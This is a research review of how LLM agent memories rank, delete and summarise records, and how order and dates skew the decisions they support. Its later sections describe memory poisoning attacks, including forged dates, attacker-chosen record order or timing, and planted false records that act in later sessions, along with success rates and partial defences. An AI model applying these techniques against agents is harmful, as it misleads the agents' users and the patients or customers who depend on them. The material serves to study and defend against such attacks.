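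| Record | Age in days | Shelf life in days | Similarity | Fitted score | Score with a 90-day shelf life for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current treatment | 10 | 98 | 0.8 | 0.722 | 0.716 |
| BRAF mutation | 160 | 3,847 | 0.5 | 0.477 | 0.084 |
| Previous treatment | 130 | 98 | 0.8 | 0.219 | 0.189 |
| Three blood pressure readings | 102 to 110 | 4 | 0.7 | 0.000 | about 0.218 |

When all records decay at the same rate, blood pressure readings more than three months old outrank a mutation that is still present and affects the choice of treatment. Fitted decay reverses this order. However, the previous treatment still scores 0.219, even though a newer record shows that another treatment has replaced it, because the score depends only on age. The most recent blood pressure reading also drops to almost zero even though no newer one exists, so a clinician looking for it could find less relevant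 records ranked above it.

Good evidence shows that facts age at different rates. In 107 Wikipedia articles, Karhade found that opening sentences lasted a median of 43 days, while the articles' categories never changed. The evidence that fitted decay rates improve search is weaker. On 200 queries over synthetic data, ranking quality (maximum 1) was 0.274 without a time term, 0.015 with one decay rate for everything and 0.260 with fitted rates. Fitting the rates recovered most of the quality lost to uniform decay but did not beat leaving time out, even though the synthetic facts aged according to the same kind of model.

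The result for uniform decay is also hard to interpret. When records of one fact are equally similar to the query, a single decay rate always ranks the newest first, and the newest is normally the current one. The failures therefore probably came from competition with records of other facts. Karhade suggests that Generative Agents has the same problem, but treats its score as a product. The score is a sum, which limits how much age can lower a record's score.

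### A memory built to counter recency and success bias

Chergui, Catalan Cid and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Unbiased Collective Memory for Efficient LLM-Based Agentic 6G Cross-Domain Management*, designed a memory to offset two tendencies, retrieving mostly recent records and retrieving mostly successes. Two agents manage part of a simulated mobile network. One tries to save energy by using less radio bandwidth, the other tries to reduce delays by running processors faster, and they negotiate a compromise. Their shared memory stores earlier negotiations and ranks them by

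$$\text{score} = \text{overlap} + 0.5\,e^{-\theta\,\text{age}} + \text{failure bonus} - \text{repetition penalty}$$

Overlap is the number of keywords that a record shares with the current situation, divided by the number of distinct keywords in the two combined. The bonus is 1 if the earlier settings broke the limit on delay, 0.5 if the agents reached no agreement, and 0 for a success. The penalty grows with a record's similarity to records already selected.

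In the first version of the study, the agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash for 50 trials. The records they retrieved were 10.1 trials old on average, compared with 3.3 for an ordinary memory, and included 1.8 successes per failure, compared with 5.5. Two negotiations ended without agreement, compared with seven for the ordinary memory and nine without any memory. The difference between two and seven out of 50 could easily be chance ($p \approx 0.16$ on Fisher's exact test). The design also changed several things at once, so the result does not show that retrieving older records helped.

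Chergui and colleagues attribute the retrieval of older records partly to slow decay, but they set $\theta$ to 5. If age counts whole steps, as their formula implies, the time term falls to 0.7 percent of its starting value after one step. Old records would then be retrieved because the time term has almost no effect on scores beyond the first step.

A revised version measures how much the retrieved records differ from a representative sample, with 0 for a perfect match. A store that returns the latest records scored 9.62. Timing accounted for 9.35 of that, because network traffic changes gradually and the latest records are nearly identical. The new memory scored 0.76. The failure bonus affected this index far more than the weight or speed of the decay did, but it can retrieve only failures that the store has kept.

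The improvement in decisions was much smaller. These are the distances from an ideal compromise between the two agents, where lower is better:

| Memory | Distance |
|---|---|
| New memory | 4.66 |
| A-MEM, a graph-based memory | 4.82 |
| Latest records only | 4.89 |
| Similarity only | 5.13 |
| Generative Agents score | 6.18 |
| No memory | 7.00 |

Removing more than 90 percent of the measured bias brought the agents only 5 percent closer to the ideal than using the latest records did. This difference of 0.23 is about as large as the variation between runs of the new memory, 0.20. A-MEM came second despite having the second-highest bias. When conditions change slowly, the latest records may be a good guide to the present even if they are a poor sample of the past. This version used a fixed rule to make decisions, so it did not test how a language model would use the same records.

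### Missing, wrong and forged dates

A time term is only as reliable as the dates it uses. When a record has no date, the program needs a fallback, and the choice of fallback can affect the score more than the rate of decay does. OpenClaw takes the date of a daily note from its file name. It exempts general notes from decay, so an outdated statement in one keeps its full weight. For other files, it uses the time of the last change, so correcting a typo in a file last changed 180 days ago raises its multiplier from 1.6 to 100 percent.

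Wrong dates cause similar errors. If the score uses arrival order, the potassium result that arrived late in the hospital example looks like the newest one. A future date can be worse, because a plain exponential formula gives it a multiplier above 1. With a 30-day half-life, a record dated 30 days ahead gets double its normal score unless the program sets a limit.

An outsider who supplies a document, email or web page can often choose its date. In the allergy example, redating a 30-day-old record to today would add 0.97 to its score, unless the score also depended on who supplied the record. Generative Agents measures recency from the time a record was last retrieved, which is harder to forge because the agent's own program sets it. But anyone who can ask questions that make the agent retrieve a record can keep that record recent.

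*Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested how models respond to misleading dates in text. Seven models, including GPT-4o, ranked 100 passages by relevance. They then ranked the passages again with invented publication dates one year apart, running from the oldest on the top passage to the newest on the bottom one. The average date of the top ten moved later by up to 4.78 years, and one passage moved 95 places. A complete reversal of the ranking would have moved the average date by 90 years, so the average effect was small. The effect of the dates may be smaller still, because the top ten started with the oldest dates and even random reshuffling would have made it look newer.

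*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects. Models received two versions of a Wikipedia page and a question about a date after both. In one case, the older version placed an ice hockey player with the Columbus Blue Jackets and the newer one with the Boston Bruins. Each version carried its true revision date and an invented collection date. One collection date was the day in the question, and the other was the day after.

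Swapping only the collection dates, so that the older version of a page carried the date given in the question, lowered the accuracy of five open models by 38 to 51 percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77 to 28 percent. On a separate set of pages, accuracy still fell by 38 to 51 points when the models were told not to choose by collection date. The effects were small in GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

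The models in this experiment tended to favour a date at or close to the one in the question, and swaps between distant dates had much less effect. A recent date would therefore have an advantage when the question is about the present. The models did not simply choose the latest date, since the older version had the earlier collection date when they chose it.

Both experiments test how a model reads dates in text that is already in its prompt. No published study appears to have forged the dates that a memory system uses to score records for retrieval and measured how often the agent's decision changed.

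## How storing and summarising let the latest record displace earlier ones

An agent can retrieve only the records still in its memory. Many agents rewrite, merge or delete old records as new ones arrive, to save space and avoid contradictions. Unlike a low retrieval score, which hides a record from one search, deletion removes it from every later decision.

### Add, update, delete or do nothing

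In *Mem0* (2025), Chhikara, Khant and colleagues describe a memory that handles each new fact in one of four ways. After each exchange with the user, a language model extracts the facts that seem worth keeping. For each fact, the program finds the ten most similar records in the memory, and the model chooses an operation:

| Operation | When the model chooses it | Effect on the memory |
|---|---|---|
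| Add | No similar record exists | The fact becomes a new record |
| Update | The fact adds detail to a record | The fact replaces the record if it contains more information |
| Delete | The fact contradicts a record | The program removes the record |
| Do nothing | The fact is already there or is irrelevant | None |

Arrival order matters because the model compares each new fact with those already in the memory and, if two contradict, deletes the one that arrived earlier. The published algorithm does not compare event times. In the hospital example, the memory already holds the bedside potassium of 4.8 when the laboratory files its older result of 6.1. If the model treats the two as contradictory, it deletes the 4.8, which is the more recent measurement. If the results had arrived in the order the blood samples were taken, it would have deleted the 6.1. Taken literally, the algorithm never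 adds a fact that caused a deletion, so the memory would end up with no potassium result, though a working system would presumably add the new fact.

The same rules can preserve a stale value. If the model classifies a brief correction as an update, the correction won't replace a longer old record, because it contains less information.

Newer systems still overwrite records. In *Uni-Mem* (2026), an update replaces a record's text and keeps only its identifier. The instructions allow updates only when a record is corrected or superseded, but the model has to recognise those cases. In one trace from *AtomMem* (2026), whose agent reads an article section by section, the model writes, "Since Entry 6 is more recent, I choose to delete Entry 2." An article can describe an earlier event in a later section, so a recently added entry may describe an older event. *MemBuilder* (2026) replaces outdated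 text about the user's identity and preferences, but when an event is updated, it adds a new entry and keeps the old one.

Mem0 stopped updating and deleting records in April 2026. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that overwrites sometimes erased key information and deletions sometimes removed facts that mattered later. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the new version keeps both cities, so the agent can still understand a remark about "your old neighborhood". On LongMemEval, a test of long-term conversational memory, scores rose from 79.5 to 93.6 for questions about updated facts and from 51.1 to 97.0 for reasoning about time. The release also changed the search and began storing the agent's own statements, so it is unclear how much of these gains came from keeping old records.

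If a system keeps every version of a record, conflicts between old and current values have to be resolved when the record is read. On BEAM, a test with histories of up to ten million tokens, the new version of the system scored 35.7 on resolving contradictions at one million tokens, its lowest score among the ten categories at that length.

### First-in-first-out deletion

A memory with limited space needs a retention rule. The simplest is first in, first out, which deletes the earliest arrival whenever a new record needs room. Suppose the hospital memory has room for two records. The nurse's note arrives first, then the bedside 4.8, then the laboratory's 6.1, so the memory deletes the note and keeps both measurements. An administrator later rebuilds the memory from a backup that lists records by event time. Now the 6.1 arrives first, so the memory deletes it and keeps the note and the 4.8,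 even though no one has changed the records or the rule.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReplayLens*, tested this hazard with an agent that chose among four strategies for selecting a classifier's training examples. The agent could consult the scores from earlier choices. Its memory had 16 slots and passed up to 8 of them to the model. They compared four memories:

- First in, first out.
- A memory that retained records by event time.
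- A memory that retained records by a fixed priority based on their identifiers.
- A memory of binned averages, which grouped records by a description of the action and stored each group's mean score.

In development runs, loading the same records in a different order changed the text retrieved from the first-in-first-out memory in all 64 cases, but did not change the text retrieved from the other three memories.

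Xu and colleagues then compared a first-in-first-out memory with binned averages on 48 new histories. With the first-in-first-out memory, disagreement between orders exceeded disagreement between repeated runs in one order by 0.57, where 1 would mean that every decision changed. With binned averages, the difference was 0.003. Reordering affected the quality of the decisions much less. It lowered the agent's average score from 0.673 to 0.668 with the first-in-first-out memory and left it at 0.673 with binned averages. An agent without any memory scored 0.669, so reordering erased the small benefit of the first-in-first-out memory.

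Binned averages don't change because addition gives the same total in any order. Xu and colleagues state the general condition as

$$S = s_0 + \sum_t \phi(k_t, u_t)$$

where $S$ is the final state of the memory, $s_0$ is its starting state, and $\phi$ turns an action $k_t$ and its score $u_t$ into a contribution. The contribution must not depend on the record's place in the sequence. A mean satisfies this condition if the memory keeps a running total and a count for each group.

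An average also hides real changes, as in the ten-estimate example. Retaining records by event time passed the same test and would keep the latest value identifiable if the dates are correct.

When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra complete histories and reordered the records, keeping each action with its score, none of its decisions changed. It always chose the action with the best average score, which matched the action in the latest record only 20 percent of the time. For this task, a capable model combined the records correctly when it could see them all, and the storage rule introduced the order effect. Numerical scores are easier to combine than conversations, however, and in a related test the small model Qwen3-8B changed 15 percent of its choices when the records moved.

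### Keeping one record from each cluster

Consolidation can lose a record even when the memory has plenty of room. A common form groups similar records into clusters and keeps one representative of each. Xu and colleagues built a deliberately simple version for RoutePrism, their method for tracing order effects. It measures the similarity of two records as the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. A record joins a cluster if this ratio is at least 0.055, and the memory keeps only the last record to arrive in each cluster.

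This threshold is low, since two records with 100 distinct words each reach it if they share 11 words. Each test user had four to seven records, all conversation sessions, and the program formed 1.7 clusters on average across all possible orders. It therefore usually reduced a user's whole history to one or two sessions, which makes large order effects likely.

Xu and colleagues built each memory twice from the same sessions, once in the benchmark's listing order and once in reverse, without changing the text or dates. They used 63 questions from 29 users, chosen because order was judged in two readings to be something that should not affect the answer. For each question, they divided the number of sessions that both memories exposed to the model by the number that either exposed. This overlap averaged 0.057 for the cluster memory, so the two versions exposed mostly different sessions.

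A second memory kept the last three arrivals and had an overlap of 0.166. The length of the histories almost entirely determines that figure. With four sessions, the first three and the last three share two of the four, an overlap of 0.5. With five, they share one of the five, an overlap of 0.2, and with six or more they share none.

Answers differed between sessions, with a noise-corrected disagreement of 0.53 for the cluster memory and 0.49 for the last-three memory. Accuracy was 44 percentage points higher in reverse order with the cluster memory, but only 3 points higher with the last-three memory (95 percent interval −18 to +24). With the last-three memory, accuracy rose on some questions and fell by about the same amount on others, so comparing average accuracy would have missed most of the effect.

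Reversing the order helped the cluster memory because the sessions containing the answers tended to come early in the benchmark's lists, like the account of making a budget in the earlier example. The memory kept the last session to arrive and discarded earlier ones, and reversal moved the early sessions to the end. A version that kept the first session to arrive showed the opposite pattern.

To find the step responsible, Xu and colleagues let arrival order affect only the grouping or only the choice of which session to keep. Fully reversing the order changed the exposed sessions for 4 of the 63 questions when it affected only grouping, and for all 63 when it affected only the choice of session. Two milder rearrangements each changed them for 2 questions through grouping, and for 63 and 41 questions respectively through the choice of session.

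They also tried every possible order. About 80 percent of orders left a different set of sessions in memory than the original order did. A session that supported the answer survived for 12 percent of questions in the original order, 64 percent in reverse, and 32 percent on average across all orders. When both steps always ran in the listing order, arrival order no longer affected the memory, but the supporting session still survived for only the same 12 percent of questions.

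### Restoring the lost record

Keeping a different set of records does no harm if it contains the same facts. Xu and colleagues therefore selected questions for which one order kept a supporting session and the other lost it. They compared four prompts with the same length and number of sessions. The first contained the supporting session, which in the budgeting example was the user's account of making the budget. The second lacked that session and contained the later financial remark instead. The third had the supporting session put back, and the fourth had another of the user's sessions, without direct support, in its place.

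The percentages of correct answers from GPT-5.6 Luna were:

| Memory | Supporting session present | Lost | Restored | Other session added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last arrival in each cluster (33 questions) | 87.5 | 21.0 | 88.1 | 28.0 |
| Last three arrivals (36 questions) | 94.0 | 26.9 | 91.7 | 16.7 |

Restoring one session recovered 67 points with the cluster memory and 65 with the last-three memory. Without that session, the model did about as well as guessing among the four possible answers. Adding a different session of the same length did not help much, so the recovery came from the session's content. With the cluster memory, the four proprietary models in the study recovered between 67 and 81 points, while Qwen3-8B recovered 21 points, with an interval that included zero.

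These figures measure the effect of losing a session that the question needed, not the average effect of reordering a history, and they come from two memories with very little room. Xu and colleagues found much smaller effects in more realistic designs. Reversing the order changed the text that MemoChat, which summarises conversations by topic, wrote for all 63 questions, but the noise-corrected disagreement was only 0.06. A-MEM changed the tags and descriptions on its notes, but the prompts for these questions stayed identical. Histories of four to seven sessions give such systems little to compress, so the effect could be larger in long use.

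Longer histories made the loss worse for memories that keep recent arrivals. On 470 LongMemEval questions with 38 to 62 sessions each, Luna used a memory that kept the last eight sessions to arrive. It answered 20.6 percent of the questions correctly when sessions arrived in the normal order and 8.1 percent when they arrived in reverse. For questions about updated facts, the drop was 39 percentage points. Reversal hurt because the latest sessions tended to contain the current value, and the memory treated them as the oldest. Importing a user's history in the wrong order can make an agent give outdated values even if every session carries the correct date.

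### A test for any memory system

The method works on other systems because it requires only the ability to load records in a chosen order and ask questions. The tester builds one memory in each order and asks each the same question at least twice. With two answers from the original order, $F_1$ and $F_2$, and two from the reversed order, $R_1$ and $R_2$, the order effect for that question is

$$D = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{j=1}^{2} \mathbf{1}[F_i \neq R_j] \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbf{1}[F_1 \neq F_2] + \mathbf{1}[R_1 \neq R_2]\Big)$$

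where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match. The first part is disagreement between orders and the second is disagreement within one order. Suppose the original order gives "yes" twice and the reversed order gives "yes" and then "no". Two of the four pairs across orders differ, which gives 0.5. The average disagreement within an order is also 0.5, so $D$ is 0. If each order gives one "yes" and one "no", $D$ is −0.5. A single question therefore says little, and only the average over many questions estimates the effect. Questions about the same user share a memory, so Xu and colleagues resampled whole users, rather than individual questions, to calculate their intervals.

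The tester should use questions whose correct answers don't depend on the order of the records. The tester should also log both the records each memory exposed and the text the model saw, because a list of sources would not show MemoChat's changes and the prompt would not show A-MEM's.

When a language model writes the memory, as in Mem0, two memories built from the same records in the same order can differ by chance. Repeating the question on a single saved memory does not capture this variation, so the tester should also rebuild the memory several times in each order.

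Testing accuracy on histories in their original order cannot replace moving the records and checking whether decisions change. For ReplayLens, Xu and colleagues trained two small networks to choose the action with the highest total score. One added up scores and the other processed records in sequence. Both networks made identical decisions on the original histories. Moving the records changed none of the first network's decisions, but it changed between 54 and 80 percent of the second's across five training runs.

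### Running summaries and the anchor-and-adjust model

Some agents keep a single running summary. When a record arrives, the model writes a new summary from the old one and the new record, and the program then discards both inputs. AtomMem's agent keeps such a summary alongside its database. Early records go through many more rewrites than late ones. If each rewrite has a 95 percent chance of preserving a given detail, the detail has only a 36 percent chance of surviving 20 rewrites. A summary can also favour early records, because the existing summary influences which later details the model adds.

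Psychologists have studied a similar process in people. In the anchor-and-adjust model that Hogarth and Einhorn published in 1992, a person treats the current belief as an anchor and adjusts it after each piece of evidence. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, give the formula as

$$C_k = C_{k-1} + w_k\,\big(s(e_k) - R\big)$$

where $C_k$ is the belief after the $k$th item, from 0 to 1, $s(e_k)$ is the strength of that item, $R$ is a reference point, and $w_k$ is the weight of the adjustment.

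The model has two versions. When people estimate a quantity, they compare each item with their current estimate, so $R = C_{k-1}$ and the formula becomes the running average from the ten-estimate example. When they judge whether a claim is true, $R = 0$ and strength runs from −1 for opposing evidence to 1 for supporting evidence. The weight is $1 - C_{k-1}$ for supporting evidence and $C_{k-1}$ for opposing evidence. These weights keep the belief between 0 and 1, and they make opposing evidence lower a strong belief more than a weak one.

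Suppose the belief starts at 0.5 and a person sees one supporting item of strength 0.5 and one opposing item of strength −0.5:

| Order | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting, then opposing | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Opposing, then supporting | 0.25 | 0.625 |

When one item supports a claim and another opposes it, the final belief leans towards whichever came last. If their strengths are $p$ and $-n$, the final beliefs from the two orders differ by $p \times n$, whatever the starting belief. If both items support the claim, each multiplies the remaining doubt, $1 - C$, by $1 - s$, where $s$ is the item's strength, so order makes no difference.

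*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports an experiment that found the recency effect the model predicts when the evidence conflicted. The effect was larger when the conflicting items differed more in strength, and it persisted after training. Under Bayes' rule, order would make no difference, because each independent item multiplies the odds of the claim by a fixed factor (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*). For example, an item that triples the odds and one that cuts them to a third cancel out in either order.

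Under this model, a running summary may be most at risk of letting the latest record displace earlier ones when records conflict. A summary such as "the patient is probably stable" works like $C_k$, because the next adjustment starts from a conclusion without the evidence behind it. A summary such as "nine readings of 0.2 and one of 0.9" keeps enough information to weigh the readings equally. The comparison with people is limited because a language model can copy old details word for word and need not use a consistent weight.

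### Judging after each record or once at the end

Hogarth and Einhorn also considered what happens if a person sees all the evidence before giving a judgement. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience*, a study of risky choices, describes the two processes as step-by-step revision and a single adjustment of the initial anchor to the whole series. The second can be written as

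$$C_n = C_0 + w\,\big(s(e_1, \dots, e_n) - R\big)$$

An agent that keeps its records and reads them together when a question arrives is closer to this process. An agent that keeps a running summary has to revise it step by step, before anyone has asked the question.

A single judgement is unaffected by order only if the combined strength $s(e_1, \dots, e_n)$ is the same for every ordering of the items. Hogarth and Einhorn expected recency effects in complex tasks even when people judged once at the end. In language models, the direction of the order effect varies between models. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models gave a probability after reading one piece of evidence placed at one of four positions among nine neutral texts. Qwen3's stated belief moved further when the evidence came first, whether or not the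 model reasoned at length. Claude Opus 5's moved further when the evidence came later, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear effect.

When a model updates its estimate after each item, its final estimate can also depend on the order of the items. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), language models estimated an unknown function from data points that arrived one at a time. The same points in a different order could lead them to a different final estimate, which does not happen with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for this task.

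## How one planted or well-timed record changes what an agent does

The previous section described backups and imports that accidentally put records in an unhelpful order. An attacker can do this deliberately, or add a false record and wait for the agent to use it.

### What an attacker might control

The most powerful attackers can write directly to an agent's memory. Others can only influence something the agent reads, such as a shared document, a message or an online service's reply. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for these attacks, gives the attacker control of one such input, while the user's requests, the memory software and all later tool results stay genuine. The false content becomes part of the session's history, so the agent can write it to memory when the session ends and retrieve it in later sessions. If several people share an agent, one user's messages can also become records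 that the agent consults for everyone else.

An attack can sometimes work using only true records. If a memory keeps only some of its records, an attacker who influences which ones it keeps can make the remaining evidence one-sided. If a memory revises a summary after each event, an attacker who influences when events finish can decide which record comes last. For example, an outside service that the agent depends on could answer some requests sooner than others.

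### Five kinds of interference

*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested all of these possibilities with matched pairs of memories, one clean and one poisoned. In each test, the agent chooses between a correct action and a tempting alternative that is right only under a narrow condition. In one case, a software release is failing its health check. The agent should restart the service only if the release is confirmed to have no live customer traffic, and should otherwise return to the previous release. The attack succeeds if the agent restarts the service while customers are using it.

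| Kind of interference | What differs in the poisoned memory | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The attacker writes the policy in memory directly | The decision |
| Evidence | Three of the four records are forgeries | One true record and the number of records |
| Scope | True records make the tempting action look right in more situations than it is | The number of records |
| Selection | The memory keeps a different four of nine true records | The nine candidates |
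| Path (order only) | The memory processes six true records in a different order | The six records and the update rule |

In the order-only tests, three records describe successes with the correct action and three describe successes with the tempting action. The clean order ends with records that favour the correct action, while the attacker's order ends with records that favour the tempting one.

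Except in the content tests, the model reads the records and writes a memory of at most 120 words. It then decides from that memory, without seeing the original records. Pan and colleagues built 1,016 cases in areas such as customer support and database work, and two reviewers checked every case.

They count an attack only on questions that the model answers correctly without interference. Take the questions $q$ on which the correct action $r(q)$ differs from the attacker's action $w(q)$. Let $A_0(q)$, $A_c(q)$ and $A_p(q)$ be the model's answers with an empty, a clean and a poisoned memory. The set of eligible questions $E$ and the attack success rate are

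$$E = \{\,q : A_0(q) = A_c(q) = r(q)\,\}$$

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{number of } q \text{ in } E \text{ with } A_p(q) = w(q)}{\text{number of } q \text{ in } E}$$

A question is eligible only if the model chooses the correct action both with an empty memory and with the clean one, so the model's ordinary mistakes don't count toward the attack success rate. This rule also excludes questions the model can answer correctly only with its memory. Because each model has its own set of eligible questions, the rates are not a strict ranking of the models. In the order-only tests, 88 to 98 percent of questions were eligible when the model chose from a list of actions, and 71 to 88 percent when it answered in its own words.

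### When only the order changes

These are the attack success rates in percent. All columns except the last are for multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Content | Evidence | Scope | Selection | Order only | Order only, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.4 | 19.1 | 46.9 | 52.4 | 37.1 | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.7 | 66.2 | 70.4 | 68.9 | 56.8 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 44.7 | 44.1 | 57.5 | 56.7 | 60.0 | 64.2 |
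| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.0 | 48.7 | 62.0 | 68.3 | 74.5 | 74.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.1 | 71.8 | 64.5 | 71.3 | 86.8 | 80.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.6 | 78.5 | 71.3 | 84.3 | 95.1 | 91.1 |

Reordering six true records made Claude Sonnet 5 choose the attacker's action on 37.1 percent of eligible questions (95 percent interval 31 to 44) and Gemini 3.7 Flash on 95.1 percent (92 to 98). With a second software framework, the multiple-choice rates ranged from 43 to 88 percent.

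On multiple-choice questions, reordering true records worked better for five of the six models than writing the attacker's policy directly into memory. When the models answered in their own words, direct writing worked better for five of the six. The tests therefore don't establish which attack is more dangerous.

These rates come from controlled tests and do not estimate how often such attacks succeed in deployed systems. The attacker's order is also compared with an order that favours the correct action, which makes the effect look larger than a comparison with an ordinary history would. Pan and colleagues therefore ran the same eligible questions with the records in random order:

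| Order of the records | DeepSeek, correct answers | Claude, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean order | 100 (by definition) | 100 (by definition) |
| Random orders | 77.5 | 83.5 |
| Attacker's order | 42.1 | 62.4 |

DeepSeek loses about 22 percentage points with a random order and another 35 with deliberate ordering. For Claude, the losses are about 17 points and another 21. Much of this loss would therefore occur without an attacker.

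The update rule in these tests also encourages dependence on order. The model must keep a single preferred action, revise it when a new success conflicts with it, and not invent extra conditions to resolve the conflict. Like the running summary that keeps a conclusion but not its evidence, a memory written this way leaves little room to note that each action succeeded three times.

Pan and colleagues compared this rule with three others, using only questions that were eligible under all four. The attack success rates were:

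| Update rule | DeepSeek | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the current preference after each record | 53.7 | 33.5 |
| Rewrite the policy from all records so far, after each record | 52.3 | 14.2 |
| Give newer records more weight | 99.3 | 58.0 |
| Read all the records together | 0.0 | 1.7 |

Reading the records together nearly eliminated the effect, even though they were still in the attacker's order. Reading hundreds of records together may be harder than reading six. It is unclear why repeated rewriting did so much worse for DeepSeek, since the last rewrite also had access to all six records. The policy from the previous step may have influenced that rewrite, or the instructions may have differed in some way that mattered.

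The order-only attack had no effect on a memory that stores each record separately and searches by similarity. In all 209 cases, both orders led to the same retrieved records, prompt and answer. Forged records still succeeded against this memory 50.2 percent of the time.

### The effect of the last record

Pan and colleagues tested how much of the order effect comes from the last record by fixing that record and shuffling the others in five ways. On 180 eligible questions, the agent chose the attacker's action in 9.4 percent of runs when the last record supported the correct action, and in 65.8 percent when it supported the attacker's. With the attacker's full order, the rate on the same questions was 58.3 percent. Choosing the whole sequence therefore gave the attacker no advantage over putting one suitable record last.

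The order of the earlier records still had some influence. Shuffling them while keeping the last record fixed changed whether the agent took the attacker's action on 30 percent of questions when the last record supported the correct action, and on 56 percent when it supported the attacker's.

The order seems to affect the decision mainly by changing the recommendation in the agent's memory. A separate model read the memories formed in the attacker's order and judged that they contained a recommendation for the attacker's action on 67 percent of DeepSeek's questions and 56 percent of Claude's. When the memory contained that recommendation, DeepSeek chose the action 84 percent of the time and Claude 65 percent. Otherwise, each chose it less than 4 percent of the time. The attack succeeded less often on Claude because fewer of its memories contained the recommendation and because Claude followed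 it less often.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could produce the attacker's order through timing alone. A simulated controller could change when successful events finished, but could not alter the events or directly change the memory, which processed events in the order they finished. In all 209 cases, this produced the same memory as setting the order directly. The attack success rate for DeepSeek was again 56.8 percent, but this isn't an independent measurement because the software could reuse stored model responses for identical inputs.

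Timing could also determine which records stayed in memory. In another test, the memory kept only the most recently completed events, and the controller obtained the attacker's selection in all 144 cases. The attack success rate was 68.9 percent.

In both tests, the controller had complete power over timing. All the successes it needed had already happened, and no other events arrived in between. A real attacker would usually face delays and records from other sources, which Pan and colleagues did not test. They tested several defences, which gave only partial protection.

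### A false record that acts in a later session

An attacker who plants false content doesn't need this control over timing. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied "sleeper memory poisoning." A user gives an assistant an ordinary-looking document that an attacker has tampered with, and the assistant stores a false statement about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand. The record stays in memory during later conversations, which no longer include the document. The attacker cannot see the memory and takes no part in those conversations.

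For the attack to work, the assistant has to store the false record, a later search has to retrieve it, and the model has to act on it. Pulipaka and colleagues measured these steps separately. They tested storage with 700 pairs of a document and a false record. Some records concerned the user's beliefs and preferences, and others concerned the agent's actions, such as how to handle files. They then placed false records among harmless ones in a memory and started new conversations. The table gives percentages for assistants that write their own memory. The figures for use cover only questions related to the false record, with that record already in the prompt.

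| Model | Stored, preferences | Stored, actions | Used, preferences | Used, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 42 | 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 54 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 6.5 | 69 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 67.0 | 83 | 89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 81.0 | 78 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 88.5 | 85 | 80 |

A model that rarely stores false records may still act on one that is already in its memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 6.5 percent of the false records about actions, but acted on 60 percent of those that the researchers put in its prompt. Screening records when they are stored does little against false records that enter memory another way.

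The false records had much less effect on unrelated questions. A separate model, which selected records for the prompt, retrieved the false ones 90 to 98 percent of the time when the question was related and 3 to 18 percent when it was not. Even when an unrelated false record was in the prompt, it influenced at most 17 percent of answers. Across all three steps, attacks on preferences succeeded in 41 to 74 percent of related conversations and attacks on actions in 3 to 66 percent, depending on the model. In unrelated conversations, the success rate was never above 5 percent. A planted record can therefore sit in memory for a long time with no visible effect, then influence the answer when its subject comes up.

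Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on each of three public chat services. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false record in 24 cases, and Kimi in 22. These attacks had already succeeded in the main experiment, so the results confirm that real products can store such records but do not show how often a typical attempt would work. The surrounding software also matters, since GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false records when the researchers presented documents and memory to it in the style of Claude or Gemini. Newer versions have since replaced most of the models in the study.

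Checking each record when it arrives may not be enough. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,227 cases, includes records that are harmful only in combination and records that take effect only in a certain context. These checks stopped many attacks that used a single false record, but did not reliably stop the other two kinds, because each record looks harmless when it arrives.

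### When correct records are already present

Many attack tests start with an empty memory, which favours the attacker. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, measured this effect on an agent that answers questions about hospital records. The staff share the agent's memory, and the attacker is an ordinary user. The attacker plants records that lead the agent to answer questions about one patient with another patient's data.

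With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62 percent of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53 percent against Llama-3.1-8B. When Sunil and colleagues put six correct records in the memory before the attack, the success rate fell to about 6 percent for GPT-4o-mini and to zero for Llama. Only two of those six records concerned the patient in question.

The paper explains the results differently for each model. The agent ranks records by how few single-character changes would turn them into the question. The planted records mention a second patient, so they match the question less well than correct records about the first patient do. The prompt has room for three records, and correct ones often kept the planted ones out, so the planted instruction got through in only 27 percent of tests with GPT-4o-mini. With Llama, it got through almost every time but never changed the answer, apparently because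 the model followed the correct examples instead.

Retrieving more records weakened this protection:

| Records retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 20 | 13 |
| 10 | 38 | 27 |

The memory began this stage with six correct records and four that the attacker had planted, so a search for ten should return all of them. The highest success rate for GPT-4o-mini was therefore 38 percent, compared with 62 percent when the memory began empty.

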